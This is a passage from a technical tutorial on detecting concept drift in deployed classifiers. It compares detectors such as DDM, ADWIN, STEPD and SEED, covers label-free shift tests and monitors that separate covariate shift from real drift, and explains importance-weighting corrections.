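The sum p + s crosses the warning line after 106 examples and the drift line after 239. The new model therefore starts with about 130 examples.

If the quiet period lasts 10,000 examples, s_min shrinks to 0.003 and the drift line drops to 0.109. This limit is stricter, but the alarm takes 641 examples because each new mistake only slightly changes an average over more than 10,000 examples. The delay grows roughly with the square root of the length of the quiet period. This is a drawback because users most need a prompt warning when a model has worked well for years. A later variant, RDDM, addresses the problem by discarding old examples from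 the calculation.

The original experiments could not have revealed this weakness. Gama, Medas and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial streams in which each concept lasted for 1,000 examples. DDM helped most with the more flexible learners. On the STAGGER concepts, for instance, a decision tree's final error rate fell from 26.5% to 1.6%. With a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, the gains were small, and on three of the eight streams the error rate rose slightly. DDM also raised no alarm on a set of census records from a single point in time, which should contain no drift, but one data set is only limited evidence that it avoids false alarms.

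EDDM, the Early Drift Detection Method of Baena-García and colleagues (2006), measures the spacing between mistakes instead of their rate. Let p′ be the average number of examples from one mistake to the next and s′ the standard deviation of that number. The detector remembers the highest value that p′ + 2s′ has reached and computes

(p′ + 2s′) / (p′_max + 2s′_max)

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the recommended thresholds for the ratio as 0.95 for a warning and 0.90 for drift. At 10% error, the average spacing between errors (p′) is 10 examples, with a standard deviation (s′) of 9.5, so p′ + 2s′ is about 29. If all the errors came from the period at 20% error, the sum would be about 14. In the scenario with 1,000 quiet examples, the ratio drops below 0.90 after about 190 more examples.

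Khan and Sadaoui recommend EDDM over DDM for gradual change at a moderate pace but warn that noise makes it prone to false alarms. This is because a 10% drop in the average spacing between mistakes is about the size of an ordinary fluctuation. After 100 mistakes, the average has a standard error of 0.95 examples, or nearly 10% of its value. The 0.90 threshold also doesn't tighten as evidence accumulates, so the detection delay grows in direct proportion to the stable period before the drift, reaching about 1,900 examples after a stable period of 10,000.

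### Comparing old and recent errors: ADWIN, STEPD and SEED

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, comes from Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, who wanted to spare users from guessing how fast their data change. It keeps a window W of recent errors and considers ways of cutting it into an older part of n₀ examples and a newer part of n₁. If the average errors in the two parts differ by more than a limit ε, it discards the older part. The limit is

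ε = √( (1/2m) · ln(4|W|/δ) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of values between 0 and 1 is likely to differ from its expectation. For two averages with the same expectation, the probability of a gap larger than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). Setting ε to the limit above makes this bound δ/(2|W|) for any single cut. There are fewer than |W| possible cuts, so the probability of a false alarm at any one step stays below δ.

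For a window of 1,000 errors cut in the middle, with δ = 0.002, m is 250, the logarithm is ln(2,000,000) = 14.5, and ε is √(14.5/500) = 0.17. If the error rate rose from 10% to 20% at this cut, the test would miss it, because the newer half would need an error rate of 27% for the test to detect a change.

The survey by Gama and colleagues instead defines m as the harmonic mean of n₀ and n₁, as do Khan and Sadaoui. That value is twice as large as the m used here and would lower the limit to 0.12. Hoeffding's inequality does not justify this lower limit, which would raise the bound on the probability of a false alarm at this cut from one in a million to about one in 700.

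ADWIN's guarantee makes it slow to detect small changes, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any values between 0 and 1, including ones that vary much more than a classifier's rare mistakes. A long stable period before the change helps, because ADWIN can then estimate the old error rate more precisely. After 1,000 stable examples, ADWIN needs about 4,200 more to confirm that the error rate has jumped from 10% to 20%, but after 10,000 it needs about 920.

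STEPD, the method of Nishida and Yamauchi (2007), in *Detecting concept drift using statistical testing*, compares accuracy on a short window of recent examples with accuracy on everything earlier. It uses a test of equal proportions. If a_old and a_new are the two accuracies, n_old and n_new the numbers of examples, and a the accuracy over both together, the standard form of the test is

T = ( |a_old − a_new| − ½(1/n_old + 1/n_new) ) / √( a(1 − a)(1/n_old + 1/n_new) )

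The detector raises an alarm if accuracy has fallen and a value of T this large would be very unlikely without a change. A typical setup uses the 30 most recent examples as its window, and gives a warning when that probability falls below 0.05 and an alarm when it falls below 0.003. After 1,000 examples at 10% error, an alarm requires nine mistakes in the last 30. It still requires nine after 10,000 examples, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the short window.

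This makes STEPD quick to detect large changes but poor at detecting small ones. If the true error rate is 20%, a window of 30 examples contains nine or more mistakes 13% of the time. If the rate is 10%, only about one window in 500 does, but each new example creates a new window, so false alarms accumulate. Nishida and Yamauchi later acknowledged in *Learning and Detecting Concept Drift with Two Online Classifiers* that false alarms made STEPD's predictions less accurate because it relied on a single classifier, and they proposed a version with two.

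Huang, Koh and colleagues introduced SEED in 2014. Like ADWIN, it compares an older and a newer part of a window. It stores errors in blocks, checks for a change only at the boundaries between them, and merges neighbouring blocks with similar averages, so it has fewer places to test. As with ADWIN, the basic limitation is that SEED needs enough examples on both sides of a boundary to treat a small difference as evidence of a change.

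### False alarms against delay

The next table gives the number of examples each method needs after the error rate jumps from 10% to 20%.

| Method and settings | After 1,000 quiet examples | After 10,000 quiet examples |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM (δ = 0.05, λ = 10) | 200 | 200 |
| Page-Hinkley (δ = 0.05, λ = 10) | 260 | 200 |
| DDM | 240 | 640 |
| EDDM | 190 | 1,900 |
| ADWIN (δ = 0.002) | 4,200 | 920 |
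| STEPD (window of 30) | when 9 of the last 30 are mistakes | when 9 of the last 30 are mistakes |

The table does not rank the methods, because these settings allow very different numbers of false alarms. Almost any detector can be made faster by making it more sensitive. In CUSUM, the threshold λ controls sensitivity. Lowering λ from 10 to 5 roughly halves the delay, since the total has half as far to rise. But the expected time between false alarms before the drift grows exponentially with λ, so the same change makes false alarms about 80 times as frequent.

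Setting a drift detector's threshold means weighing the harm from late alarms against the harm from false ones. When an alarm comes late, the outdated model makes more wrong predictions. A false alarm may cause a system to replace a good model with one trained on a few recent examples, and people stop trusting a detector that raises too many false alarms. The harm from each kind of error differs between a fraud system and a news filter, so no single threshold suits both.

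The trade-off also makes published comparisons hard to interpret. Researchers have commonly reported the mean time between false alarms, the mean detection delay and the share of drifts missed. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) argue that the first two can't be compared across data sets because they depend on how long a stream is and how far apart its drifts are. Average delay also usually covers only the drifts that a detector caught, so a detector that catches only the most obvious changes can look fast.

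### A benchmark with injected drift

In real streams nobody knows exactly when the drift happened, and in synthetic ones the data may be unrealistically simple. Cerqueira and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by adding drift to real data. They took seven data sets, including electricity prices, forest cover types and gas sensor readings, and shuffled each one to remove any drift it already had. They then picked a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through and altered everything after it in one of four ways:

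- Feature filtering drops every example in which a chosen input is above its earlier median. This is covariate shift.
- Class prior drift drops some of the examples with a chosen label. This is prior shift.
- Class swap gives all examples of one class the label of another. This is real drift with no change in the inputs.
- Feature permutation reorders the input columns, so that a temperature might appear where the model expects a pressure. This changes both P(X) and P(Y|X).

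Each change was either abrupt or gradual, and the gradual ones took 500 to 2,500 examples to complete. The researchers ran 50 trials for each data set and type of drift. An alarm counted as correct if it came between the start of the drift and a cutoff 500 to 2,500 examples after its end, depending on the data set. The main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (a measure of how much of the drift the detector caught). To avoid tuning a detector on the data set used to test it, the researchers chose its settings using the other six.

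The paper gives results for 14 detectors and lists another, EDDM, without results. ABCD, one of the 14, learns to compress the data and looks for a change in how well it can reconstruct them. It can monitor the model's errors or, in a version called ABCD(X), only the inputs. The following table gives average ranks for eight of the detectors, first for abrupt drift and then for gradual drift, where 1 is best.

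| Detector | Feature filtering | Feature permutation | Class prior | Class swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 4.4 / 5.9 | 2.7 / 2.7 | 3.9 / 5.0 | 1.1 / 1.9 |
| STEPD | 3.4 / 5.4 | 3.7 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 5.2 | 2.4 / 2.0 |
| ABCD | 8.1 / 11.7 | 3.9 / 4.1 | 8.0 / 9.8 | 3.6 / 5.1 |
| ADWIN | 4.1 / 6.0 | 7.6 / 11.2 | 4.1 / 6.8 | 7.1 / 7.9 |
| DDM | 7.3 / 6.1 | 11.4 / 9.4 | 6.0 / 4.7 | 9.9 / 8.1 |
| CUSUM | 5.6 / 6.3 | 11.9 / 11.9 | 6.1 / 7.3 | 9.2 / 9.7 |
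| Page-Hinkley | 13.1 / 10.9 | 12.9 / 12.4 | 11.6 / 9.7 | 10.1 / 11.1 |
| ABCD(X) | 12.7 / 13.0 | 1.0 / 3.3 | 13.1 / 13.0 | 13.1 / 13.1 |

SEED and STEPD were the most consistent detectors, and both ranked in the top three for every kind of abrupt drift. Tuning accounted for much of STEPD's success but did not improve SEED's results. Among the accurate detectors, ABCD had the fewest false alarms.

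Even the top-ranked detectors did poorly. SEED's average F1 for abrupt drift was 0.61 on feature permutation, 0.37 on class swaps, 0.30 on class priors and 0.24 on feature filtering. Under gradual drift its average precision ranged from 0.09 to 0.33, so at least two-thirds of its alarms were typically false. GMA, a detector based on a moving average, ranked first on gradual feature filtering with a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.07. It caught the drift by raising alarms constantly, and it ranked first only because every other detector also did badly.

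On the benchmark's real data, most detectors had lower F1 scores on gradual drift than on abrupt drift, even though the period in which an alarm counted as correct was twice as long for gradual drift. But gradual drift is not always harder to detect. On the synthetic streams in the paper's appendix, most detectors scored higher on gradual drift. On the SEA stream, for instance, ADWIN's F1 was 0.04 for abrupt drift and 0.54 for gradual drift. The longer period may account for some of that difference.

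ABCD(X) had the most uneven results. It detected abrupt feature permutation almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.98 and an average rank of 1.0, but scored 0.0 on class swaps and ranked 13.1. It can't detect a class swap because it doesn't see labels and the swap leaves the inputs unchanged. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that detectors that don't see labels do better when the inputs change. This holds only partly for ABCD(X), which ranked 12.7 on feature filtering even though filtering changes only the inputs. The two results probably differ because permutation destroys the relations between columns that the compression depends on, while filtering leaves most of them intact.

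The experiment differs from real systems in two ways that limit how far its results apply. Shuffling makes the examples before the drift nearly independent, as the formulas for DDM and ADWIN assume. In a real stream, mistakes often come in runs, for instance during a storm or a holiday, and these detectors respond to runs of mistakes, so false alarms could be more common. In the experiment, each label also arrives immediately after the prediction, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults.

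The third limitation is that the main results come from a single classifier, the Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. Cerqueira and colleagues tried four others on the electricity data with class swaps and judged that the ranking of detectors was largely the same. Page-Hinkley was an important exception, with an F1 of at most 0.06 with the Hoeffding tree and three of the alternatives, but 0.78 with a boosting method called OzaBoost, the same as STEPD and just behind SEED at 0.82. This result weakens the paper's suggestion that Page-Hinkley has fundamental limitations. How well a detector works seems to depend on how the classifier's errors behave, including how quickly the classifier recovers by itself.

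### Measuring accuracy after the alarm

In a June 2026 evaluation, Khan and Sadaoui retrained a classifier on recent examples whenever a detector reported drift, and scored 15 detection methods by the classifier's AUC over the whole stream. They used default settings and tested the methods on six synthetic streams with three drifts each and two real streams. Only ADWIN, RDDM and EWMA also have results in the other benchmark. EWMA tracks a weighted average of errors that gives recent ones more weight.

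The two studies disagree most about EWMA. Khan and Sadaoui found that EWMA and EDDM were the two best control-chart methods overall, but in the benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues, EWMA's average F1 for abrupt drift never exceeded 0.09. Both results can be true, because an alarm at the wrong time can still improve a model if the retraining happens to help. Cerqueira and colleagues criticise judging a detector by the model's performance because this mixes the detector's quality with the classifier's ability to adapt.

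The disagreement is also weak evidence because most of Khan and Sadaoui's scores barely differ. With naive Bayes, a simple classifier, all six window-based methods had the same average AUC, 0.55, on abrupt drift. With a Hoeffding tree on the stream Sine-abrupt, most detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.56, and guessing would score 0.50. An adaptive random forest, a group of trees that replaces its weak members, reached 0.98 on the same stream, so the stream was learnable. Retraining one model on a short window seems to have worked so badly that the choice of detector hardly mattered. On gradual drift, FTDD, a relative of STEPD, fell from 0.69 to 0.58 with the Hoeffding tree, but most other detectors changed by only a few hundredths.

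### Streams that reward trivial predictors

An older criticism is that some popular benchmark streams are so repetitive that a predictor can do well on them without learning anything. The usual example is ELEC2, a record of electricity prices in New South Wales from 1996 to 1998, which appears in the original DDM paper and in both 2026 studies. It has 45,312 examples, one for each half hour, and the label shows whether the price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. Prices that are high at 6 p.m. tend to still be high at 6:30, so the label often stays the same for several half hours in a row. A rule that ignores the inputs and repeats the last label can therefore score well.

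This favors detectors that raise frequent alarms, whether or not anything has changed. Each alarm restarts the model on the latest examples, which brings it closer to repeating recent labels. A higher score on such a stream therefore doesn't show that the detector found drift. Gama, Medas and colleagues wrote that they did not know when drift occurs in ELEC2, or whether it occurs at all.

Their own result on it was also less decisive than it looked. On the last day of data, which has only 48 examples, a decision tree trained on the examples that DDM selected made five mistakes (10.4%), against six (12.5%) for a tree trained on the whole last year and nine (18.7%) for one trained on everything. They called this result an excellent indicator of DDM's performance. On the last week, which has 336 examples, the tree trained on DDM's selection made about 67 mistakes and the one trained on everything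 made about 79.

Cerqueira and colleagues shuffle the data, which removes this flaw because the previous label is then almost no help in predicting the next one. Shuffling also removes the daily and seasonal patterns that a detector in a real electricity market would have to distinguish from drift.

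## Detecting drift when labels are late or missing

Error-based detectors work only if the correct answers arrive soon after the predictions. The owner of a spam filter, for instance, may never learn which delivered messages were spam. The inputs and the model's predictions are available immediately, so most monitoring without labels compares a window of old inputs or predictions with a window of recent ones. A two-sample test checks whether both windows could plausibly have come from the same distribution.

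### Three ways to compare two windows

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test handles one numerical input at a time, such as the length of a message. Let F(z) be the share of messages in a window that are no longer than z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two windows:

KS = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

With 100 messages in each window, chance alone produces a gap above 0.19 about 5% of the time. Testing many inputs makes a false alarm more likely, so analysts often apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 32 inputs, the gap has to exceed 0.27 to raise an alarm.

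Separate tests of each input can't detect a change in how the inputs go together. Suppose "prize" and "winner" each appear in half of all messages, at first always in the same messages and later never in the same ones. Neither word's frequency has changed, so the KS test finds nothing. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this problem by comparing whole examples. It uses a similarity function, or kernel, which is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they get further apart:

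k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

MMD² = (average k between old examples) + (average k between new examples) − 2 · (average k between an old and a new example)

If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. In the example with two words, with σ = 1, the result is 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.40. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the examples between the windows and recalculates to see how large a value chance could produce. Large windows require a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the window size.

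The third method trains a domain classifier to tell old examples from new ones, using half of each window for training and the rest for testing. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. At the 5% significance level, 61 correct answers on 100 test examples are enough to raise an alarm, as is 51% accuracy on 10,000. The examples that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new window give some idea of what changed.

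### How well the comparisons work

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an early systematic comparison of detection methods in *Failing Loudly*, using two collections of small images, handwritten digits and photographs. They altered the new data in ten ways, such as adding noise to the images, rotating them or removing some images of one class. The table gives the share of these shifts that each method detected at the 5% significance level.

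| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on each pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS on a classifier's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on the pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD on a compressed version of the images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall applied the KS test to an image classifier's class probabilities instead of the pixels. This is convenient because anyone who runs a classifier already has those probabilities. The domain classifier did badly with few examples because it has to learn the difference before it can detect it.

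The averages combine very different results for different shifts. With 100 new images, the best method detected 82% of the large shifts and 14% of the small ones. It detected the faintest noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images. It needed 10,000 images to reach a 70% detection rate when images of one digit or object had been removed, which is a form of prior shift.

Some of the shifts the tests detected were harmless. The standard training and test sets of handwritten digits are supposed to be a random split, but the tests found a significant difference between them. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right and those in the test set are more open, but these differences do not harm a classifier. With enough data, a two-sample test will flag any difference, however unimportant. Rabanser and colleagues suggested getting correct labels for the examples that the domain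 classifier most confidently classifies as new, and checking the model's accuracy on them. This requires far fewer labels than labelling the whole window.

Newer methods try to raise an alarm only when a shift is likely to reduce accuracy. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, which measures disagreement between versions of a model. The model's last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each input. D3M draws many sets of predictions from that range, counts how often each set disagrees with the model's main predictions, and records the highest rate of disagreement. It raises an alarm if that rate is unusually high compared with the rates on held-out old data. The next table gives the share of real, harmful shifts that each of five methods detected from 50 new examples, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%.

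| Method | Heart disease, other hospitals | Newly collected photographs | Tissue slides, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the classifier's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Domain classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Detectron (disagreement) | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M (disagreement) | 69% | 74% | 99% |

On the photographs, the three older kinds of test detected shifts no more often than would be expected from false alarms alone, while both disagreement methods detected most of them. D3M did slightly worse than the earlier Detectron on two of the three data sets, but it doesn't need the original training data while monitoring, which matters if those data are medical records. D3M's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on the heart disease data.

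*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, replaces the model's unknown errors with estimates and calibrates the alarm threshold so that imperfect estimates don't cause too many false alarms.

### What unlabeled data cannot show

All these methods use only the new inputs or quantities calculated from them, such as predictions, confidence scores, estimated errors and the disagreement between two models. If P(X) stays the same, so do the distributions of these quantities, even if P(Y|X) changes. When real drift raised the spam filter's error rate from 10% to 23%, the word's frequency did not change, so no test on unlabeled messages could have detected the drift, however many messages it used.

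A change in P(X) is detectable, but the inputs alone aren't enough to tell which kind of shift caused it. Suppose the word's frequency rises from 0.26 to 0.44. This could be the prior shift described earlier, in which case spam is now 40% of all mail. It could also be covariate shift, which leaves P(spam|word) at 0.31 and P(spam|no word) at 0.03, so spam would be 0.44 × 0.31 + 0.56 × 0.03, or about 15% of all mail.

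| | If it is prior shift | If it is covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mail that is spam | 40% | 15% |
| P(spam given word) | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Error if the filter delivers everything | 40% | 15% |
| Error if it blocks messages with the word | 20% | 32% |

Both explanations fit the unlabeled messages perfectly but call for opposite decisions. Telling them apart requires labels, but not many. Of 20 messages that contain the word, about 15 would be spam under prior shift and about 6 under covariate shift.

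In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general condition for calculating accuracy without new labels. Someone who knows the old joint distribution and the new P(X) exactly can work out the new accuracy of any given classifier if and only if their assumptions leave just one possible P(Y|X) for the new data.

If the assumptions determine P(Y|X), then every classifier's accuracy is determined too, because it depends only on P(X) and P(Y|X). Suppose instead that the assumptions allow two different candidates for P(Y|X), called P and Q. Take a classifier that predicts, for each input, the label whose probability under P exceeds its probability under Q by the most. This classifier is more accurate if P is true than if Q is true, so its accuracy remains unknown. Therefore, no single method can estimate accuracy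 correctly under every kind of shift.

An analyst who assumes one kind of shift can estimate the new error rate without new labels. Under covariate shift, the analyst can reweight each old error by the ratio of the input's new probability to its old one, as long as every new input was possible in the old data. Per 100 old messages, the filter that delivered everything made 8 errors on spam with the word and 2 on spam without it. The share of messages with the word has risen from 26% to 44%, so reweighting gives 8 × 0.44/0.26 + 2 × 0.56/0.74 = 15 errors per 100. Under prior shift, the weights depend on the label instead. Spam is four times as common as before, so the estimate is 10 × 4 = 40 errors per 100. Each estimate is correct if its own assumption holds, but badly wrong if the other one does.

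Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of held-out old examples. The method finds the confidence level that 10% of those examples fall below, say 0.7. If 18% of the new examples fall below 0.7, it estimates an error rate of 18%. In tests on image and language data, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. This is good evidence that confidence is informative under the shifts in those benchmarks. However, the method can't detect real drift that leaves P(X) unchanged, because its estimate would stay at 10% whatever the true error rate.

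### Monitors that name the type of change

When some labels do arrive, a monitor can try to identify what changed as well as whether something did. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, describes one that separates changes in the inputs from changes in P(Y|X). Mix equal numbers of old and new examples, and let Z mark whether each one is old or new. The mutual information I(Z; X) measures how much the input reduces uncertainty about Z. It is 0 if the input is no help and ln 2, or 0.69, if the input always gives the answer away. A standard identity splits the information that the input and label carry together:

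I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X)

The first term is the information the input gives about which window an example came from, and the second is the information the label adds once the input is known. If P(Y|X) is the same in both windows, the second term is exactly zero, however much the distribution of inputs has changed.

To estimate the two terms, Oda trains two classifiers to tell old examples from new. One uses only the input, like an ordinary domain classifier, and the other uses the input and the label. If L₁ and L₂ are their average log losses on held-out examples, then

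I(Z; X) ≈ ln 2 − L₁

I(Z; Y|X) ≈ L₁ − L₂

In the spam example, when the word's frequency rises to 0.44, the first term is 0.018 under both covariate shift and prior shift. The second term is 0 under covariate shift and 0.045 under prior shift. For the real drift that left the word's frequency at 0.26, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.033. The monitor can distinguish these cases because it uses labels, so it does not contradict the impossibility result.

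Oda's monitor compares a fixed reference window with a sliding recent one. It reports real drift if the second term is clearly above zero, and covariate shift if only the first is. If the first term exceeds 90% of ln 2, the windows barely overlap and the monitor reports "incomparable". The two terms can't add up to more than ln 2, so if the first is 0.65, the second can't exceed about 0.04, even if the correct answer to every input has changed. A small second term is then no evidence that P(Y|X) is unchanged. The appropriate response to an "incomparable" result is to collect more data or choose a new reference window.

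The estimates depend on the classifiers. If the input-only classifier misses a pattern that the label reveals, the second term is too high. Oda constructed such a case in a companion paper, *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026). The estimate was 0.024 when the true value was zero, and a more flexible pair of classifiers removed the false signal.

For the main test, Oda ran the monitor ten times on each of four kinds of synthetic stream. Two had real drift, one had covariate shift and one had no change. The monitor raised no false alarms, detected all 30 changes with delays of 500 to 1,650 examples, and classified each one correctly. Zero false alarms in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9% per run. The runs also did not test the third verdict, because none of the covariate shifts came near the 90% limit.

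A further experiment measured whether knowing the type improves what a system does next. Each retraining used 2,000 labels.

| Policy | Accuracy, SEA (real drift) | Accuracy, STAGGER (real drift) | Accuracy, covariate shift | Labels spent retraining under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 86.7% | 60.4% | 89.4% | 0 |
| Retrain after every alarm | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.6% | 2,000 |
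| Retrain only for real drift | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.4% | 0 |

Retraining after covariate shift used 2,000 labels and gained 0.2 points. The zero in the last row does not count the labels the monitor needs to calculate its second term. A system that already labels its recent examples would therefore avoid the retraining but not the labelling.

Oda's paper is a single-author preprint, and its evidence comes mainly from synthetic streams. The exception is INSECTS, a benchmark with five documented changes linked to temperature. On INSECTS, the monitor attributed every change to a mix of covariate shift and real drift, and its second term was low when it compared separate periods with the same conditions. These results are encouraging, but nobody knows the true size of either component in those data.

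The companion paper has a test closer to the problem of changing labelers. Oda swapped the labels of two similar forest types in a region containing 22% of the examples, as a new annotation guideline might. Tests on the inputs detected no change, while the second term gave a clear signal. On a set of photographs with labels from many people, the method detected random errors in 10% of the labels but not differences between real groups of annotators, such as fast and slow ones. Those differences may have been too small to detect, so the result doesn't show that the groups agreed.

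The WATCH monitor (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) also separates covariate shift from real drift, but it examines examples one at a time. It scores how badly the model predicted each new example, then calculates a p-value, roughly the share of earlier examples with a score at least as bad. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The monitor bets against that even spread. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each example by

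1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the stake by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The full method spreads its stake over several such bets. If the p-values really are even and independent, the stake has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c. An alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, however long monitoring continues. An ordinary 5% test offers no such protection if someone repeats it every day.

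A second monitor applies the same betting method to the inputs alone. When it signals a change, WATCH estimates importance weights and uses them to recalculate the p-values, so it can adapt to mild covariate shift without raising an alarm. If only the main monitor then raises an alarm, WATCH diagnoses real drift. If both do, it diagnoses covariate shift too extreme to correct. This rule can mislead when the inputs and P(Y|X) change together, because both monitors may respond and WATCH would attribute the change to the inputs. Oda's monitor reports real drift in that situation.

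Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH by introducing artificial changes into real data sets on medical spending, bike rentals and superconductors. It detected real drift after averages of 116, 190 and 173 examples, respectively. A method that tracked the model's error rate directly, with a comparable limit on false alarms, took 537, 603 and 803. An unweighted version of WATCH had almost the same delays as the weighted one, but it also raised alarms under harmless covariate shift, which the weighting prevented.

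The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the importance weights are correct. If they are wrong, WATCH may raise an alarm even though P(Y|X) has not changed. Prinster and colleagues have also corrected a theoretical error in earlier versions of the paper, which overstated how generally the p-values are independent. The corrected theorem requires each new example to be independent of the order of past ones, given their values. This condition holds in the covariate-shift setting that WATCH uses, so the error does not affect the experiments.

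Oda wrote a new implementation of WATCH and ran it on the synthetic streams. It detected the STAGGER changes within 51 examples, far sooner than Oda's monitor, but missed three of five SEA changes. It also raised alarms on two of five streams with no drift. These results suggest that WATCH is better for sharp changes and Oda's monitor for subtle ones. However, Oda developed the competing monitor, and WATCH's performance could depend on details of the implementation.

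### When outcomes arrive late

Both monitors need labels to detect real drift, so a delay in the labels delays the alarm. Oda found that with prompt labels, the monitor detected real drift after 1,300 examples. When the labels arrived 1,000 examples late, it took 2,300, and when they arrived 2,000 late, it took 3,300. The delay did not affect detection of covariate shift, which needs no labels.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), another single-author preprint, examines what a fraud team can learn while it waits for labels. The data cover 182 days and 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of which were fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days, injected drift into later periods and withheld the labels for 30 to 180 days. In place of the missing labels, three proxies tracked the distribution of the model's scores, the distribution of the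 inputs and the model's uncertainty. Together they detected covariate shift, and a mixture of covariate shift and other drift, in every monitoring window. As the theory predicts, they never detected changes in the labels that left P(X) the same.

Other proxies give some information about outcomes, but each can mislead. A rise in customer complaints may point to bad decisions, or it may follow from a new company policy. The first fraud reports arrive within days, and a team can extrapolate from them if it knows what share of fraud customers usually report that early. The estimate will be too low if fraudsters switch to schemes that take longer to notice. Drift in fraud is especially hard to detect because criminals have a reason to keep their transactions looking ordinary, so P(Y|X) can change while P(X) hardly moves.

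Proxy monitoring can therefore show that recent inputs and scores resemble those on which someone last checked the model, but not that the model is still accurate. Solozobov concludes that teams need periodic checks against true labels. A small random sample can be enough. Suppose a spam filter's owner has people read 100 random messages each month. The filter would make 16 or more mistakes on them only 4% of the time at its original error rate of 10%, but more than 95% of the time at 23%, the rate after the undetectable drift.

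Paying people to provide labels works for spam, because someone can read a message today and classify it, but not for a three-year loan, because nobody can know this year whether the borrower will default in the third. Preference data are more like spam. Developers can ask people to compare two responses at any time, so labels for a reward model are missing mainly because they cost money.

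## Correcting and updating a model

The right way to repair a model after detecting drift depends on what has changed. Under covariate shift, the old labels are still correct, so the old examples only need to be reweighted. Under prior shift, a developer can often fix the model's outputs with a few multiplications. Under real drift, some of the old labels are now wrong, so the developer needs new ones.

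### Reweighting old examples after covariate shift

Let L(x) be a model's expected loss on input x. If P(Y|X) hasn't changed, L(x) hasn't either, so the model's average loss on the new inputs is

Σ_x p_new(x) · L(x) = Σ_x p_old(x) · w(x) · L(x), with w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

The right-hand side is an average over old data in which each example counts w(x) times, where w(x) is called the importance weight. Training on the weighted loss fits the model to the new inputs without new labels. When the share of messages containing the spam filter's word rises from 0.26 to 0.60, an old message with the word gets a weight of 0.60/0.26 = 2.31, and one without it gets 0.40/0.74 = 0.54.

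Weighting doesn't improve that filter, because its estimates of P(spam|word) and P(spam|no word) were already right. It helps when the model family is too simple to fit the data everywhere, as with the straight line fitted to y = x². Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the new ones between 0.5 and 1. The weights are 2 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half, and the weighted line is y = 1.5x − 0.54. Its average squared error on the new inputs is 0.00035, a sixteenth of the old line's 0.0056.

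*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) reviews recent work on very flexible models, much of which suggests that they may not need importance weighting. Most of that work assumes that the model family contains the true relation between inputs and outputs. Under that assumption, simple models don't need weighting either.

If the new inputs had fallen between 1 and 2, no weights could have helped, because the old data contain no examples there. Importance weighting requires overlap, meaning that every input that occurs now could also have occurred before.

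Even with overlap, unequal weights waste data. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted examples would give an equally precise average:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

Of 1,000 old messages, 260 have a weight of 2.31 and 740 have a weight of 0.54. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,600, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,600, or about 625 messages. If a word instead goes from 1% of messages to 50%, the ten old messages that contain it get a weight of 50 each and carry half the total weight, which reduces the effective sample size to about 40.

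Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, link this quantity to a guaranteed limit on the gap between weighted training error and error on new data. The limit grows as one over the square root of n_eff/n. They also prove that adding inputs can never raise the effective share of a large sample. If ten independent words each went from 0.26 to 0.60, the 1,000 messages would count as only nine. They sensibly advise dropping uninformative inputs before weighting, but dropping an input that affects the label, such as whether the sender is a stranger, can turn covariate shift into real drift.

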